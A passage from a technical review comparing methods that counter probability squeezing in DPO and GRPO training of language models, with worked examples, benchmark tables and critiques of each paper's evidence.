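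A gate based on the whole response can also miss the tokens that cause squeezing. For example, if a 60-token rejected response has 59 tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.0001, the geometric mean is about 0.77 and the 10th percentile is 0.9. Both gates stay open, and the unlikely token is pushed down at full strength. A response that goes wrong at a single word could look like this. The selective penalties for GRPO described earlier avoid the problem by adjusting each token separately.

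Zhang, Cai and colleagues combine the cooling weight with two other changes: they take most rejected captions from the model itself, and they modify the SFT stage that comes before DPO. Their SFT loss includes the penalty

$$\lambda \max\bigl(0,\; C + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\bigr)$$

averaged over a batch. They say it keeps enough probability on rejected captions, but the formula does the opposite. It switches on when rejected captions are too likely and pushes them down until their average log-probability falls below $-C$. This may still help, because a downward push on likely text tends to flatten predictions. Entropy did stay higher than in ordinary SFT.

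With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match human ones, compared with 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for SFT. On MMMU, a test of questions about images, it scored 74.6, compared with 71.1 for DPO and 71.8 for SFT. The cooling weight reportedly contributed most of the gains.

### Slowing growth along steep directions

Luo and colleagues change where the model computes its gradient instead of weakening the rejected response's push. As noted earlier, negative steps enlarge the gap between the prediction and the label, $r = p - e_s$, fastest where the loss curves most steeply. After a small negative step on token $s$, this gap becomes

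$$r' \approx (I + hH)\,r, \qquad H = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

The matrix $H$ gives the curvature of the loss in each direction of logit space. One step multiplies the gap along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $1 + h\lambda$. In the five-word example, the highest curvature is about 0.37, and moving in that direction mainly raises the logit of "mat" relative to that of "floor".

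Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a technique for steering training away from such steep regions. At each step it moves the parameters a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. For a negative step, increasing the loss means making the rejected token more likely and the top token less likely. SAM therefore computes the update from a flatter distribution, which gives the top token a smaller boost.

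If the detour changes the logits by $\rho\,(e_s - p)$, the growth factor becomes approximately $1 + h\lambda - h\rho\lambda^2$. The correction is proportional to the square of the curvature $\lambda$, so it is strongest where squeezing is fastest. With $h = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the highest growth factor in the example falls from 1.37 to 1.30. Pushing down "moon" with this update raises the probability of "mat" from 0.600 to 0.681, while an ordinary step raises it to 0.696.

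Ordinary SAM needs two full gradient calculations per step. Luo and colleagues' version perturbs only the output layer's weights, so it adds very little computation. They report that it improved DPO on several benchmarks with Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

The method slows squeezing but doesn't stop it. In the example, the logit of "moon" falls by 0.98 instead of 0.99, and this downward push doesn't weaken as the word becomes less likely. The benchmark gains are also weak evidence about squeezing, because SAM often improves models in ordinary supervised training, where there are no negative gradients.

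### Pulling probability back after an error

In reinforcement learning, Wang, Li and colleagues add an upward pull to the penalty for a wrong answer. Their method, Anchored Policy Optimization, leaves updates on right answers unchanged. For each token $y_t$ in a wrong answer, it lowers

$$1.05\,\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \;-\; \frac{0.1}{Z} \sum_{k \in S} \pi(k)$$

The first term is a slightly stronger version of the usual penalty, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the answer. The set $S$ contains the reference model's eight most likely tokens, except $y_t$. $Z$ is the reference model's total probability for that set. The second term has a minus sign, so lowering it raises the set's total probability.

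This helps most when the model's most likely token is wrong. Suppose the reference model gives the same probabilities as the current one in the five-word example, and $S$ draws on only the top three words. If the update penalises "mat", the pull makes the logits of "floor" and "sofa" rise about 18% more than they would from the penalty alone.

The pull does not help when the penalised token is unlikely. If the update penalises "moon", the set contains "mat", "floor" and "sofa". The pull raises each word's logit in proportion to its current probability, so "mat" gains the most. To first order, "floor" and "sofa" lose probability, although the pull is meant to protect them. This effect is in the same direction as squeezing but tiny, about 0.5% of the rise that the penalty itself gives the logit of "mat".

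The pull also has the weakness that Wang, Li and colleagues criticise in ordinary negative updates. Because it raises the probability $p$ rather than $\log p$, it can do little to restore a valid alternative whose probability has fallen almost to zero.

On average over five mathematics benchmarks, the method scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher than GRPO on Pass@1 and 1.5 to 3.3 points higher on Pass@K, depending on the model. The pull seems to matter, since removing it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Pass@1 from 50.67 to 48.86 and its Pass@K from 78.07 to 76.26.

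Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's predictions on the Minerva benchmark were less concentrated after training with the paper's method than with GRPO. Average entropy was 0.485 compared with 0.405, and the average probability of the top token was 0.849 compared with 0.878. Accuracy was also slightly lower, at 19.9% compared with 20.4%. The predictions may be less concentrated simply because the model learned less from its rewards, so the measurement doesn't show whether penalties on unlikely tokens caused the difference.

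### Training on the model's less likely answers

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, leave the GRPO update as it is and try to undo its effects afterwards. Their method, Steering Probability Squeezing, alternates between two phases. The first samples eight answers per question and trains on them with GRPO as usual. The second selects three of the eight, favouring those with low probability, and raises their likelihood. In practice, this second phase closely resembles SFT on the model's own answers, though Huo and colleagues call it inverse reinforcement learning.

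Many of the selected answers are wrong, because the method adds right answers only when there are too few wrong ones. By design, then, it raises the probability of answers that GRPO has just pushed down. Ren and Sutherland's SFT on rejected responses is similar, but it comes before the negative updates.

The best-known result comes from BRUMO, a benchmark from a Brown University mathematics contest. After training on 3,000 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a Pass@128 of 63.33, compared with 53.33 when trained with GRPO. Each problem counts for 3.33 points, so the difference is three problems. The table averages the scores over all five contest benchmarks.

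| Model | Training questions | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, SPS | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3,000 | 36.7 | 42.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 1.5B | 5,000 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 1.5B | 10,000 | 37.3 | 45.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 7B | 3,000 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 7B | 5,000 | 50.7 | 48.7 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| 7B | 10,000 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

The smaller model scored 40.0 on Pass@128 and 3.0 on Pass@1 before training. GRPO therefore reduced the range of problems it could solve without making it more accurate, and SPS avoided that loss. SPS improved the larger model's Pass@128 by less and usually left it less accurate than GRPO did. With 5,000 questions, the larger model did worse under SPS than under GRPO on both measures.

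It is also unclear how the extra phase could have much effect. Its learning rate is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a thousandth of GRPO's, and each round includes only four steps. Under an optimiser such as Adam, where the learning rate largely sets the size of each step, those four steps together would move the parameters about 1/250 as far as a single GRPO step. Unless the printed rate is wrong, ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the gains.

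The paper's mathematical argument for squeezing is also wrong. The proof lowers only the penalised token's logit. This raises every other token's probability by the same factor, which contradicts the proof's conclusion that nearly all of them lose probability. The proof omits the rise in the other logits, which causes squeezing.

Huo and colleagues tried to measure squeezing. They generated each model's greedy answer to every problem and calculated its log-probability, which should be higher if the model has concentrated probability on its most likely tokens. On AIME 2024, the average was −124.3 for both the starting model and SPS, and −122.4 for GRPO. That is a small difference over 30 problems, and longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities regardless of squeezing. For AIME 2025, they report the same value to seven decimal places for GRPO, SPS and another method called GSPO. This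 is almost certainly a copying error, so these figures can't support the claim.

In a separate check, the SPS model's answers were slightly less similar to one another than the GRPO model's, with similarity scores of 86.8 and 88.2. But the starting model scored 88.3, so GRPO had not made the answers more alike.

### Less squeezing, or only better scores?

Huo and colleagues write the GRPO objective as a penalty on $p$ instead of $\log p$, much like the formula that Wang, Li and colleagues use to introduce squeezing. Such a penalty would already push down less on unlikely tokens, but the losses that both methods train with do not weaken the push in this way at the first update on a sample. The table shows what each method does to the push on unlikely tokens, alongside the evidence on concentration.

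| Method | Push on a very unlikely response or token | Evidence of less concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-Gated DPO | Weaker relative to the upward push, down to 0.7% or 44% | Argmax tokens rose less and unrelated responses fell less, in Pythia-410M |
| Cooling-Weighted DPO | Weaker relative to the upward push, with no lower limit | Top tokens held less probability in selected examples, in a 72B model |
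| Logit-space SAM | Almost full strength | Mainly a theoretical analysis |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | Slightly stronger than GRPO at first | Higher entropy for one model on one benchmark |
| Steering Probability Squeezing | Same as GRPO | Small difference on one set of 30 problems |

Mouiche and Bahi provide the best evidence of reduced squeezing because they tracked the argmax tokens and unrelated responses, as Ren and Sutherland did, but their main measurements come from a very small model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found lower concentration in a much larger model but changed several parts of training at once. For the other three methods, the benchmark results are stronger than the evidence that squeezing decreased.

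Weaker training could also produce some of these results. Researchers could check this by stopping ordinary DPO at the same gap between chosen and rejected responses as the modified method, or by stopping GRPO at the same accuracy. If the modified method still puts less probability on the tokens that were most likely before training, the change to the update has reduced squeezing rather than just slowed training.
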